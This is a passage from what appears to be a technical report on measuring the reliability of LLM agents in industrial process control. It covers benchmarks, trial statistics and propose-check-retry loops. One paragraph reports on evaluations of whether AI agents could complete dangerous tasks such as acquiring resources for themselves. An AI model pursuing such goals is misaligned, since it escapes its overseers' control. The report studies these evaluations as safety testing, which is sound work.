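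Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and in 141 of 160 (88.1%) with heavier rewording. The heavier version also added irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request, so the drop can't be attributed to phrasing alone. Operators also add irrelevant details and correct themselves, which makes the result more relevant to a control room.

Gupta made roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls go wrong through timeouts, refusals because of too many requests, incomplete answers and changed data formats. The success rate fell by 7.5% for a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and by 10% for one that also reflects on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52. Gupta takes this as evidence that simpler designs cope better, but with so few faults the difference could easily be due to chance.

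ReliabilityBench is more useful for its method than for its numbers. Its results give little support to its claim that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20% to 40%. The largest gap in its breakdown by subject is between 87.5% for single runs and 75% for two successes in a row. The paper describes running five tasks twice at each setting, which can't produce those percentages.

The type of fault matters too. After a timeout, the agent gets an error message and can try again, but a stale reading looks like any other reading. Gupta lists stale data as a fault that a retry can't fix. In a plant, the equivalent is a frozen sensor that keeps reporting a normal temperature while the tank heats up. An agent that handles every timeout correctly may still miss this fault.

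### Repeating the same tool calls

Checking whether an agent succeeded requires a correct answer, which is often unavailable in a working plant, but checking whether it repeats the same tool calls only requires running the task again. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined whether this consistency check can substitute for checking success. Six models each ran 19 tasks ten times, using simulated tools such as a calendar and a product database that always gave the same response to the same input.

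One score compared the order in which the agent used its tools between runs, and the other compared the arguments, the values it passed to each tool, such as a date or search term. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. Vague requests reduced agreement in arguments from 0.72 to 0.52, a larger effect than the choice of model.

Agreement in tool order was correlated with success. Where it was 0.90 or higher, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Agreement in arguments had no clear relation to success. Yagubyan therefore proposes tool order as a warning signal that takes little effort to compute and describes differences in arguments as benign.

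The correlation between tool order and correctness is modest, at 0.32, so tool order accounts for about a tenth of the variation in correctness. The correlation is also partly a result of the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had called all the required tools, so skipping one lowered both scores. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the answers are correct, since an agent that blamed the sensor every time the cooling failed, whatever the cause, would have perfect agreement.

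The finding about arguments is the least likely to carry over to a plant. In these tasks, an agent could write "Alice" or "alice" and find the same contact. When an assistant changes a temperature setpoint, the argument is the new temperature, so two runs could agree perfectly on tool order while one sets 71 °C and the other 91 °C.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of differences between runs first appeared in the first two tool calls, and recommends monitoring just those. But even the hard tasks averaged only about three calls, so runs had little room to diverge later. The short tasks may also explain why order was fairly stable in this study but varied in Rabanser and colleagues' study. Neither result justifies monitoring only the first two steps of a forty-step procedure.

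### Tests built from industrial data

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on questions about machinery, which none of the earlier tasks involves. The team built the test at IBM with real records from four chillers and two air-handling units that cool data centres. It includes 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 descriptions of how equipment fails, and 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. Over 18 months, the team and reliability engineers wrote 141 questions of the kind maintenance staff ask. Forty-two of them need several specialised agents to work together, for example one that reads sensors and another that forecasts from the readings.

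In one test question, an agent is asked to predict a chiller's energy use for a given week, but the readings for the preceding days are all zero because the chiller was off. The correct response is to report that there isn't enough data, so an agent that produces a plausible forecast fails. A test that only checked whether the agent called the forecasting tool properly would miss this failure.

A language model scores each run against a written description of a good response, with separate marks for completing the task, retrieving the right data and verifying the result. This method can score open-ended answers, but the score depends on another model's judgement.

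The best results are well short of what plant operators would want. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that GPT-4 completed 91 of 139 scenarios, about 65%, and that GPT-4.1, the top model on the published 2026 leaderboard, reached about the same. Both are old models, so the figure reflects the leaderboard more than current technology. The benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios, and the 65% does not cover the expanded set.

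The failures were concentrated in three kinds of task: counting things across many documents, combining data from several sources, and working out how pieces of equipment are connected when no document states it directly. Knowing this is more useful to an engineer than knowing the average success rate, because ordinary database software does the first two well, and the assistant at the two gas power plants used a fixed map of the control logic for the third. A single completion rate doesn't show whether the same questions fail on every run. If they do, a plant could stop using the model for those questions.

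Patel and colleagues also tested 42 scenarios from a live deployment, and a domain expert judged more than 90% of the results correct. This figure may be higher than the 65% because the questions were easier, the agent was different or the judge was more lenient. Both figures measure how well an assistant answers questions about equipment and plans its maintenance, not how it behaves while a process is running and its own last action has changed the readings.

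### An examination for reactor operators

Professional examinations offer a standard that predates language models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactor operators, used to set a multiple-choice test called the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which covered plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. Candidates needed 80% to pass, with no rounding up. The NRC last held the examination in 2021.

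Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested Gemma 4 31B on 697 usable questions from 14 past exam papers. They chose a model that anyone can download and run on one workstation because nuclear operators often can't send plant documents to an outside service. They trained it further on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question banks, with worked explanations written by a stronger model, and let it look up passages in engineering handbooks. The table shows the better of two look-up methods in each case.

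| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| As downloaded | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| With handbooks | 64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| With extra training | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| With extra training and handbooks | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |

A model with exactly an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, so passing eight of 14 papers is about what to expect from a model right at the pass mark. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the model passes the examination, and they note that nobody would call a person with this record reliably qualified.

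The NRC drew most questions in each exam from its public banks, so the model's training data could have included them. Hwang and colleagues removed exact matches from the training set. When they also excluded test questions that closely resembled training questions, the score rose only from 79.77% to 79.80%.

The best version had two weaknesses that its average score doesn't show. It scored only 68% on one 2015 test paper, although the untrained model had done nearly as well on that paper as on others of its type. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the training questions covered the paper's topics poorly. The best version also scored 68% on questions with a diagram, compared with 83% on text-only questions, while the untrained model scored 71% on the same diagram questions. The extra training therefore didn't visibly improve the model's ability to read diagrams, which a plant assistant would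 need to do constantly.

A score like this is evidence of knowledge, but part of it can come from guessing. Someone who knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 80% on average. A low score may be more useful to a plant than a high one. The untrained model, which scored 52%, lacks basic knowledge that every licensed operator has had to show, so a plant has good reason not to rely on its diagnoses.

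A high score on the examination doesn't show whether the model can carry out a procedure. Each question supplies the necessary information and four answers, one of them correct, and a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. To restart a feed pump, an assistant has to find the current version of the right procedure, confirm that the starting conditions hold, act in the right order, and check after each action that the equipment responded. A model might explain perfectly why low inlet pressure damages a pump, but still misread a tag number and start a pump with its inlet valve closed. The examination score also can't be used as the per-step success rate in a calculation like p^n, because the questions aren't steps in a procedure.

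The study also tested each question once per version, with randomness switched off. It therefore gives no value for pass^k under normal settings and doesn't show whether a reworded question would get the same answer.

The NRC never treated the exam paper as sufficient for people either. It does not cover a particular plant's rules, technical specifications (the limits within which a reactor must operate) or emergency procedures. Candidates also had to pass a written examination for their own site and an operating test. An equivalent test for an assistant would repeat whole procedures many times, with some requests reworded, some readings missing and some valves that fail to move when commanded.

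## What a count of successful trials can prove

An assistant that restarts a simulated feed pump correctly 50 times in a row may be almost perfect or may just have been lucky. One that fails once in 40 attempts on average still has a 28% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. A count of successes therefore can't establish the true failure rate, but it can rule out rates so high that the count would be very unlikely.

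### From a clean record to a limit

Suppose each run fails with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, a clean record of 299 runs would occur slightly less than 5% of the time. After such a record, either p is below 1% or the assistant has had a stroke of luck with odds of less than one in 20. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that p is below 1%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit after n clean runs:

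p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Making the limit ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed | Position on the SIL scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Top of SIL 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Between SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Between SIL 2 and SIL 3 |
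| 1 in 10,000 | about 29,960 | Between SIL 3 and SIL 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 299,600 | Bottom of SIL 4 |

The last column gives only a sense of scale, since a SIL requires much more than a success rate. SILs come from IEC 61508. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, that standard recommends this kind of probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

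A test can allow for failures if it is longer. To rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, a test that permits one failure needs 473 trials, and one that permits two needs 628. The testers have to choose how many failures to permit before they start. If they plan 299 trials, see a failure and then extend the test to 473, they have given the assistant two chances to pass, and the confidence is below 95%.

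Confidence also isn't the probability that the assistant is good. If a plant tests 100 assistants, of which 99 fail 1% of the time and one never fails, about five of the 99 will complete 299 trials without a failure by luck. Most of the assistants that pass will therefore be ones the test was meant to reject.

### Ten out of ten

Published tests of language models in process control include scores of 10 out of 10, 50 out of 50 and 12 out of 14. At 95% confidence, 10 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and 50 with a rate of up to about 6%. HSE assumes that a human operator fails once in 10 demands, and it takes 29 trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that an assistant does better.

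An assistant that succeeds in 12 of 14 trials has an observed success rate of 86%. The usual exact method finds the lowest and highest true success rates that could plausibly have produced this result, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end. These are about 57% and 98%, so the assistant could fail in anywhere from about 2% to 43% of attempts.

Small counts are just as weak for comparing assistants. Suppose two equally good assistants are tested, one on 10 runs and the other on 14, and two of the 24 runs fail. About a third of the time, both failures will be among the 14 runs, and a table would show success rates of 100% and 86%.

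A perfect score is even weaker evidence when developers have picked the best of several versions. An assistant that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of ten successful runs in a row. If developers try 20 versions of a prompt, each with that failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will score ten out of ten. Retesting the chosen version on cases that weren't used to choose it removes this effect.

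### When 300 runs are not 300 trials

The limit holds only if the trials are independent, come from the operational profile, and all test the same unchanged system, and if someone notices every failure. Tests of assistants often meet none of these conditions.

Independence between trials is the easiest condition to violate. Suppose a team runs ten fault scenarios 30 times each and sees no failures. If the assistant's success depends mostly on the scenario, the repeats add very little, and the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 300. The assistant could still fail on up to 26% of the plant's possible scenarios. GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt at many of METR's longer tasks, which suggests that this is a realistic worry. The team still needs repeats to measure how consistent the assistant is on one scenario, but it has to test new scenarios to learn how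 the assistant handles others.

A random sample from the operational profile has a different weakness, because it contains few rare situations. In the invented plant described earlier, 98% of alarms are routine and 2% involve two faults at once. A random sample of 299 alarms would contain about six with two faults. Even if the assistant diagnoses all six correctly, its failure rate on such alarms could be as high as 39%. To establish a 1% limit for them, a plant would have to test the assistant on 299 two-fault alarms without a failure, and its log may not contain that many. The profile can also change once the assistant is in use, for example if operators bring it only the alarms they can't explain themselves.

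An assistant may not stay the same long enough to build up a record. Strictly, each change to the model, the prompts or the manuals starts a new count, even if the change is a fix. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure that the fix caused.

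Unnoticed failures raise the limit on the failure rate. If the scorer, whether a person or another language model, catches only half of the wrong answers, the limit doubles, and 299 apparently clean trials rule out failure rates above 2% rather than above 1%. Diagnoses are particularly hard to score. If an upset clears up by itself, nobody may establish its cause, and a wrong diagnosis can be logged as a success.

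### Why testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software whose failures could kill many people. Civil airliners, for example, had a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude when software has run for some period without failing. In their model, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

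t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the length of the clean record. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of another 10,000. To expect a billion failure-free hours with even odds, the observer would first have to see a billion.

Fixing faults during the test doesn't close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. Developers who patch an assistant's prompt after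 each mistake will probably see a similar pattern, with quick gains on common alarms and slow progress on rare ones.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would take about 1.14 million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel.

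They allow one theoretical exception, for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check each answer.

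The exception matters more for a plant assistant than it did for flight software. Operators may consult an assistant a few times a day, while a simulator can run many cases at once. Even if they were run one at a time, at a minute each, the 29,960 trials needed for a limit of one in 10,000 would take about three weeks. Computing time is therefore not a serious obstacle at the failure rates anyone might reasonably claim for an assistant today. The hard part is finding thousands of different plant situations in realistic proportions, with a trustworthy answer for each. A plant that has ten serious upsets a year would need about 30 years to collect 299 real ones.

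### Adding evidence from before the test

Testing is rarely the only evidence. Engineers may have reviewed the code, proved some of its properties, or seen it work for years at another site. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results. An assessor first uses the other evidence to judge how plausible each possible failure rate is (the prior), then updates that judgment with the test results.

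Littlewood and Strigini used this method and found that 1,000 hours of testing supports a claim of a million hours only if the assessor more or less believed the claim beforehand. A good record on earlier projects adds little. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success on the next project is only 11 in 12.

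A full prior also requires the assessor to give an opinion on every possible failure rate, even those for which there is no evidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the chance that a system will handle its next m demands without failure.

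Readers can work through the simplest version of the formula by hand, using invented figures. A short piece of fixed code refuses any temperature command above a limit. After reviews, a proof and long use elsewhere, the assessors are 90% sure that the code contains no faults. They say nothing about the other 10%. The code then handles 1,000 test commands correctly, and the plant's operators want to know the chance that it will handle the next 1,000 correctly too.

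The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is a moderate failure rate. If the rate were high, the test would almost certainly have exposed it, and if it were tiny, it would do little harm later. The worst value turns out to be about one in 1,400, which gives the code a 49% chance of passing the first 1,000 commands and the same chance of passing the next. The probability of a clean future is therefore at least

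(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49 × 0.49) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49) ≈ 0.97

The observer with no prior opinion could claim only 50% after the same test. If the assessors were just 50% sure the code had no faults, the guarantee would be 83%.

A single failure would reduce this guarantee to zero, because it would prove that a fault exists and the assessors made no statement about how bad a fault could be. Salako and Muhammad show that to avoid this, the assessors need at least two further beliefs about the code if it does have a fault, such as the probability that its failure rate is below one in a million and the probability that it is below one in 10,000. With some weaker beliefs, no later run of successes could restore the claim after a failure.

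Nobody could reasonably be 90% sure that a language model never makes a mistake, so the prior for the assistant itself has to be much weaker. Another calculation by Salako and Muhammad shows how much testing this requires. With a prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% chance of handling the next 46. A conservative assessor who accepts only the probabilities which that prior gives to failure rates below one in a million and below one in 10,000 needs 46,861, about ten times as many. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. Conservative Bayesian inference can therefore reduce the testing needed for simple fixed components around an assistant, because strong prior evidence can exist for them. For the language model, it mostly shows how much of an optimistic result came from the choice of prior.

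*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how more clean runs can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence when the runs may depend on one another and the prior evidence is weak. A long clean record may mean that the system is good, although even a good system with independent runs should fail occasionally in a very long test. It may also mean that the system falls just short of the target and each run tends to repeat the result of the one before. The second explanation fits better as the record grows, so an assessor who can't rule out such dependence can't resolve the doubt by repeating the same kind of test.

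### Reliability estimates for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts these methods in a framework called HIP-LLM. It estimates the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated operational profile. The framework groups tasks into subdomains, such as two kinds of programming question, and groups related subdomains into domains. The operational profile supplies the weights for combining them. HIP-LLM uses a range of priors instead of a single one, so it produces a range of probabilities.

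The same model can be much more reliable for one user than for another, depending on their mix of tasks. In published results, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly in one reading test and 55.2% in another. If nine in ten of a user's tasks resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, its average success rate is 87%, and it has about a 26% chance of completing ten tasks in a row. If the proportions are reversed, the average is 59% and the chance is about 0.5%.

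HIP-LLM also uses results from related subdomains when it estimates reliability in a subdomain with few trials. This helps when the subdomains are alike. But GPT-4o did far worse on one of the two reading tests, even though the study puts both in the same domain. If the study had included only a handful of questions from the harder test, the good results on the easier test would have raised the estimate for the harder one. In a plant, many successes on sensor faults could similarly hide a weakness on valve faults.

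The study used public benchmarks weighted by size, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that such stand-ins don't suit real deployments. They also exclude agents whose tasks depend on each other through memory or tools, because HIP-LLM treats each task as an independent trial in a new session. A plant could meet that condition with an assistant that answers separate questions, or by counting each complete agent run as one trial if both the agent and the simulated plant start afresh every time. In a working plant, however, the equipment carries the effects of one run into the next.

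### One prompt, a hundred times

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models 90 prompts from a benchmark of requests that a model should handle safely, mostly by refusing. Evaluations usually sample each prompt one to three times, but Broadwater sampled each one 100 times at the lowest randomness setting, and 50 and 20 times at two higher settings. Another language model judged the answers.

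With three samples per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99, and many prompts produced no failures. With more samples per prompt, every model had fewer failure-free prompts. This is expected because a model that fails on a prompt 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all three samples, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100.

The failure rates depended heavily on the definition of failure. When Broadwater counted only harmful answers, the model Gemma 3N failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 20B failed 1.3%. Adding other cases in which a model should have refused but didn't raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%. Counting gibberish as well left Gemma at 19.5% but raised GPT-OSS to 7.8%. Gemma's rate was therefore 2.5 to 11 times that of GPT-OSS.

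Broadwater found that estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That may be enough to measure an average failure rate of several percent, but 50 samples of one prompt without a failure are still consistent with a 6% failure rate on that prompt, and 100 are consistent with 3%. He also describes the independence of the samples as an approximation, and notes that shared conditions on the provider's servers could make the estimates look more certain than they are.

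The word "accelerated" comes from electronics, where engineers run components hot to make them fail sooner, then use a physical model to convert hours at high temperature into hours of normal use. Language models also have a temperature setting, which controls randomness, but no such conversion exists for it. GPT-OSS even failed less often at the higher setting, about 3% of the time compared with 8% at the lowest. Littlewood and Strigini had already argued that stress testing ordinary software is more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability. The same is probably true of prompts. A plant can apply this by repeating the few requests that matter most, at the settings the assistant will actually use.

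### Testing a long task in pieces

Long procedures are hard to repeat in full, so a tester might set up the state at the start of each stage and test the stages separately. If the whole procedure needs every stage to succeed, each stage still needs as many tests as the whole procedure would. Suppose each of five stages passes 299 tests without a failure. The chance of that result is the product of the five success rates, raised to the power 299. That product is the success rate of the whole procedure, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%, the same as for 299 complete runs without a failure. Ten successful tests of each step in a 50-step procedure add up to 500 successes, but they are still consistent with a 26% failure rate over the whole run. If some stages have fewer tests than others, the least-tested stage sets the limit.

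Testing each stage separately shows which stage is weak, and after a change to one stage, the tester may be able to repeat only that stage's test. But these tests are valid only if the prepared states resemble those the agent would reach by itself. Because of self-conditioning, an agent that reaches stage four after making mistakes may do worse than one that starts there fresh.

The arithmetic is very different when the aim is to prevent a sequence of events. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. A "clean sheet" in these tests means the agent never succeeded, whereas a clean record on a pump restart means it never failed. The task has several milestones that the agent must pass in order, and testers try each one separately.

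In one published test, two models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Ten failures at one milestone are weak evidence, but completing the task requires passing all four. Together, each model's 40 failures imply, with 97.5% confidence, that its probability of passing all four in a single run is below about one in 16,600.

In practice, this limit depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails at a milestone. If each failure sends it back to the start, the record shows that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the record shows this for only ten attempts.

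The calculation could also apply to a plant accident that needs several things to go wrong in order, such as the assistant proposing a bad setpoint, the checker accepting it, and the operator not noticing. If everything returns to normal whenever the checker or the operator catches the error, the sequence has to start again. But some errors persist. If an alarm stays switched off after a mistake, one of the conditions for an accident is already met until someone finds it, and far fewer attempts are safe.

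Multiplying small probabilities this way also requires each one to stay small whatever has already happened. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which one hidden cause decides every attempt. If that cause is present 9% of the time, separate tests of two milestones would each show a 9% success rate, and multiplying these would give 0.8%, but the agent would complete both 9% of the time. In a plant, a frozen temperature sensor could be such a cause, since it might mislead the assistant, the checker and the operator at once. Testing the three separately, each with its own random faults, wouldn't reveal the problem. The testers would have to freeze the sensor in the simulator and run the whole chain.

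## How a propose, check and retry loop raises the success rate

In most of the calculations so far, an agent's decision takes effect immediately. In many research prototypes, though, an action goes ahead only after a checker accepts it. If the checker rejects it, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. This retry loop, also called reprompting, can make a mediocre model much more useful, but it works only on some kinds of error.

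Much of the published work on such loops in process plants comes from Javal Vyas, Milapji Singh Gill, Mehmet Mercangöz and their colleagues at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg.

### From fault to action

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the propose, check and retry loop most fully. One of its test cases is a simulated reactor that heats up because its cooling valve has stuck nearly closed.

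Monitoring comes first and needs no language model. Statistical software compares temperatures, flows and valve positions with their normal ranges and reports a fault when they drift outside. In the study, this software also diagnoses the fault, so the loop starts with the type of fault already known.

Software then looks up the affected equipment in a knowledge graph, which is a database of the plant's parts, operating states and limits and the links between them. It adds the results to the language model's prompt. One LLM agent proposes the operating state to aim for, and another proposes the commands. In the reactor, the commands are new setpoints for temperature, liquid level and inlet flow.

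Next, a digital twin with the same fault simulates the proposal, and fixed rules check the result for problems such as breached limits or slow recovery. If the model proposed only a lower temperature, for example, the rules would reject the proposal because the reactor can't reach that temperature with the valve stuck.

The reason for the rejection goes into the next prompt. Where engineers can predict the likely mistakes, software selects a prewritten explanation. Otherwise, another LLM writes one from the list of violations. In their tutorial on the method, Vyas and colleagues recommend naming the limit, the size of the breach and the valve or pump involved. They claim this leads to an acceptable proposal much faster than a bare refusal, but give no figures. Given these details, the model might propose a lower inlet flow, which reduces the heat from the reaction, and the checker might accept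 it.

If the checker accepts nothing within the permitted time or number of attempts, the fallback takes over. The limit on attempts is essential because an agent without an effective limit can keep calling models and tools indefinitely, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes. Common agent frameworks let developers cap the number of turns, but a cap helps only if it covers the loop in question.

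### What the loop gains

Let p be the chance that a proposal is right, and a the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. Assume for now that the checker accepts every right proposal and that each attempt is independent of the others. An attempt then ends in rejection only if the proposal is wrong and the checker catches it, which has a probability of

r = (1 − p)(1 − a)

The first attempt produces a right action with probability p. A second attempt happens only after a rejection, so it adds r × p, a third adds r² × p, and so on. Adding these up for a limit of m attempts gives the chances of the three possible endings:

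- right action: p(1 − r^m) / (1 − r)
- wrong action: (1 − p)a(1 − r^m) / (1 − r)
- fallback: r^m

The table shows the results for a strong and a weak model with a checker that misses one wrong proposal in ten (a = 0.1).

| Chance that a proposal is right | Attempts allowed | Right action | Wrong action | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.0006% |
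| 30% | 1 | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 30% | 2 | 49% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 5 | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| 30% | no limit | 81% | 19% | 0% |

With five attempts, the weak model takes a correct action 73% of the time instead of 30%. Wrong actions also rise, from 7% to 17%, because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong proposal to get past the checker. That is still far below the 70% of actions that would be wrong without a checker.

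Retries raise the share of runs that end in some action, but they don't make those actions more likely to be right. The weak model's accepted proposals include seven wrong ones for every 30 right ones, whether the limit is one attempt or a hundred, because the ratio of right to wrong, p to (1 − p)a, doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Whether more attempts are worthwhile therefore depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with a fallback. Going from one attempt to five replaces 53 fallbacks in every 100 cases with 43 right actions and ten wrong ones. That might be worthwhile if the fallback is an expensive shutdown and a wrong action only wastes some product, but not if a wrong action could damage the reactor.

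A better checker reduces wrong actions. If it missed only one wrong proposal in 100, the weak model with five attempts would take a wrong action 1.9% of the time instead of 17%, but fallbacks would rise from 10% to 16%.

Real checkers also reject some correct proposals. If this checker rejected a fifth of the correct proposals and still accepted a tenth of the wrong ones, the loop with the weak model would end in a correct action 65% of the time, a wrong action 19% of the time and a fallback 16% of the time.

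The formulas assume each retry is independent of earlier attempts, but in the loop the model also receives feedback on what was wrong. If that feedback doubled the weak model's chance of a right proposal to 60% on every later attempt, five attempts would give 88% right actions, 11% wrong ones and 1% fallbacks. Useful feedback therefore improves the ratio of right to wrong actions, which repetition alone can't do.

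Passing a check also shows only that the output meets the conditions tested. *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, a newer model than those in the fault-recovery tests below, to write control software. After each task, ordinary software checks that the new file is valid code, loads properly and contains the parts that later tasks need. If the file fails, the model receives the original instructions, the error message and the whole failed file. According to the paper, this is more robust than a single attempt but doesn't guarantee that the code does what it should. A controller that opens a valve when it should close it could pass all these checks.

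### When the same error comes back

The assumption most likely to fail is that attempts are independent. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in 80% of situations, and always wrong in the other 20%. Its average is 72%. With five attempts and the original checker, which misses one wrong proposal in ten, the formula gives a success rate of 96%. The true rate is 79%, because retrying never produces a right action in the situations where the model is always wrong.

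The outcome in that situation depends on whether the model repeats the same error. If it makes the same wrong proposal every time, a checker with fixed rules gives the same result every time. Nine times in ten, the case ends in a fallback, as it would have after one attempt, but later. If the model makes a different wrong proposal each time, each one has a 10% chance of passing the check, so retrying up to five attempts raises the chance that the plant carries out a wrong action from 10% to 41%.

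Vyas and colleagues distinguish correctable errors, which disappear after feedback, from systematic errors, which keep coming back. The average success rate on the first attempt doesn't separate the two. A model that is right 72% of the time in every situation would gain a great deal from the loop, while the model in the example gains only seven percentage points.

### Checking each step of a long run

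The loop can also check single steps, which matters most in long procedures. In the earlier example, repairing nine errors in ten raised the success rate of a 100-step run from 37% to 90%. A single retry is enough to achieve this. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the checker catches 90% of the wrong steps and the agent retries each of those once, the chance of getting a step right becomes

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.99891

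and 0.99891^100 is about 0.90.

More retries would add almost nothing. Even unlimited retries would only raise the success rate to 90.4%, because nearly all the remaining failures come from wrong steps that the checker accepted. A checker that caught 99% of errors would raise the rate to 98%, still with only one retry.

This result again holds only if a second attempt can fix the errors. If a model always performs 99 of 100 steps correctly and always fails on the other, it also averages 99% per step, but no run succeeds. At best, the loop can catch that step and hand over to the fallback each time.

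### A test on 200 maps

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested the loop on finite state machines, which map a system's operating states and the permitted moves between them. The model received a map and had to list a path from a starting state, which represented a fault, to a target state, which represented normal operation. The checker followed the path and reported any move the map didn't allow. The model then had up to five retries.

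They generated 20 random maps for each of ten sizes, ranging from four states with four moves to 25 states with 300 moves. That makes 200 maps, although the abstract gives the total as 180. The table shows averages over the ten sizes.

| Model | Valid path on the first attempt | Valid path after up to five retries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 53% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% |
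| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |

The loop corrected every error that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made. The small Llama model made far more errors, and the loop corrected only about one in six. On the 20 maps of the largest size, Llama found a valid path for five on the first attempt and for six after all the retries. If each retry had been an independent attempt with the same 25% chance of success, it would have solved about 16.

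Part of the explanation is that Vyas and Mercangöz had set the models' randomness to zero, so a retry could differ much from the previous answer only if the model used the feedback. The new prompt told the model to avoid the paths it had already tried, but most retries returned one of those paths anyway. Vyas and Mercangöz describe this as a failure to follow instructions.

The checker in this test could compare every move with a complete map, so it should not have accepted any invalid path. The results therefore measure how often the loop found a valid path, not how often a weaker checker would accept wrong actions. The program also had no working fallback. It kept the last path after the fifth retry, even if that path was invalid, so the Llama version ended with an invalid plan in 39% of cases. In the paper's general method, a conservative policy or a human operator would take over at that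 point.

The results contain two inconsistencies. For the smallest maps, they show GPT-4o-mini improving from 75% to 100% with an average of zero retries, which is impossible. The average shortest-path length also differs between models for maps of the same size, so the three models may not have received the same maps. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between Llama and the other two models.

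This task doesn't require a language model. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores a map outwards from the start, always finds a shortest path if one exists. Vyas and Mercangöz measured how much longer the models' paths were than the shortest ones, so they must already have had the correct answers. On average, GPT-4o's paths were up to half a move too long, and GPT-4o-mini's up to about one move. The test is still a useful measure of how well models respond to feedback. In the same paper, Vyas and Mercangöz also applied the loop to two small heaters, where temperatures changed continuously.

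### A clogged pipe

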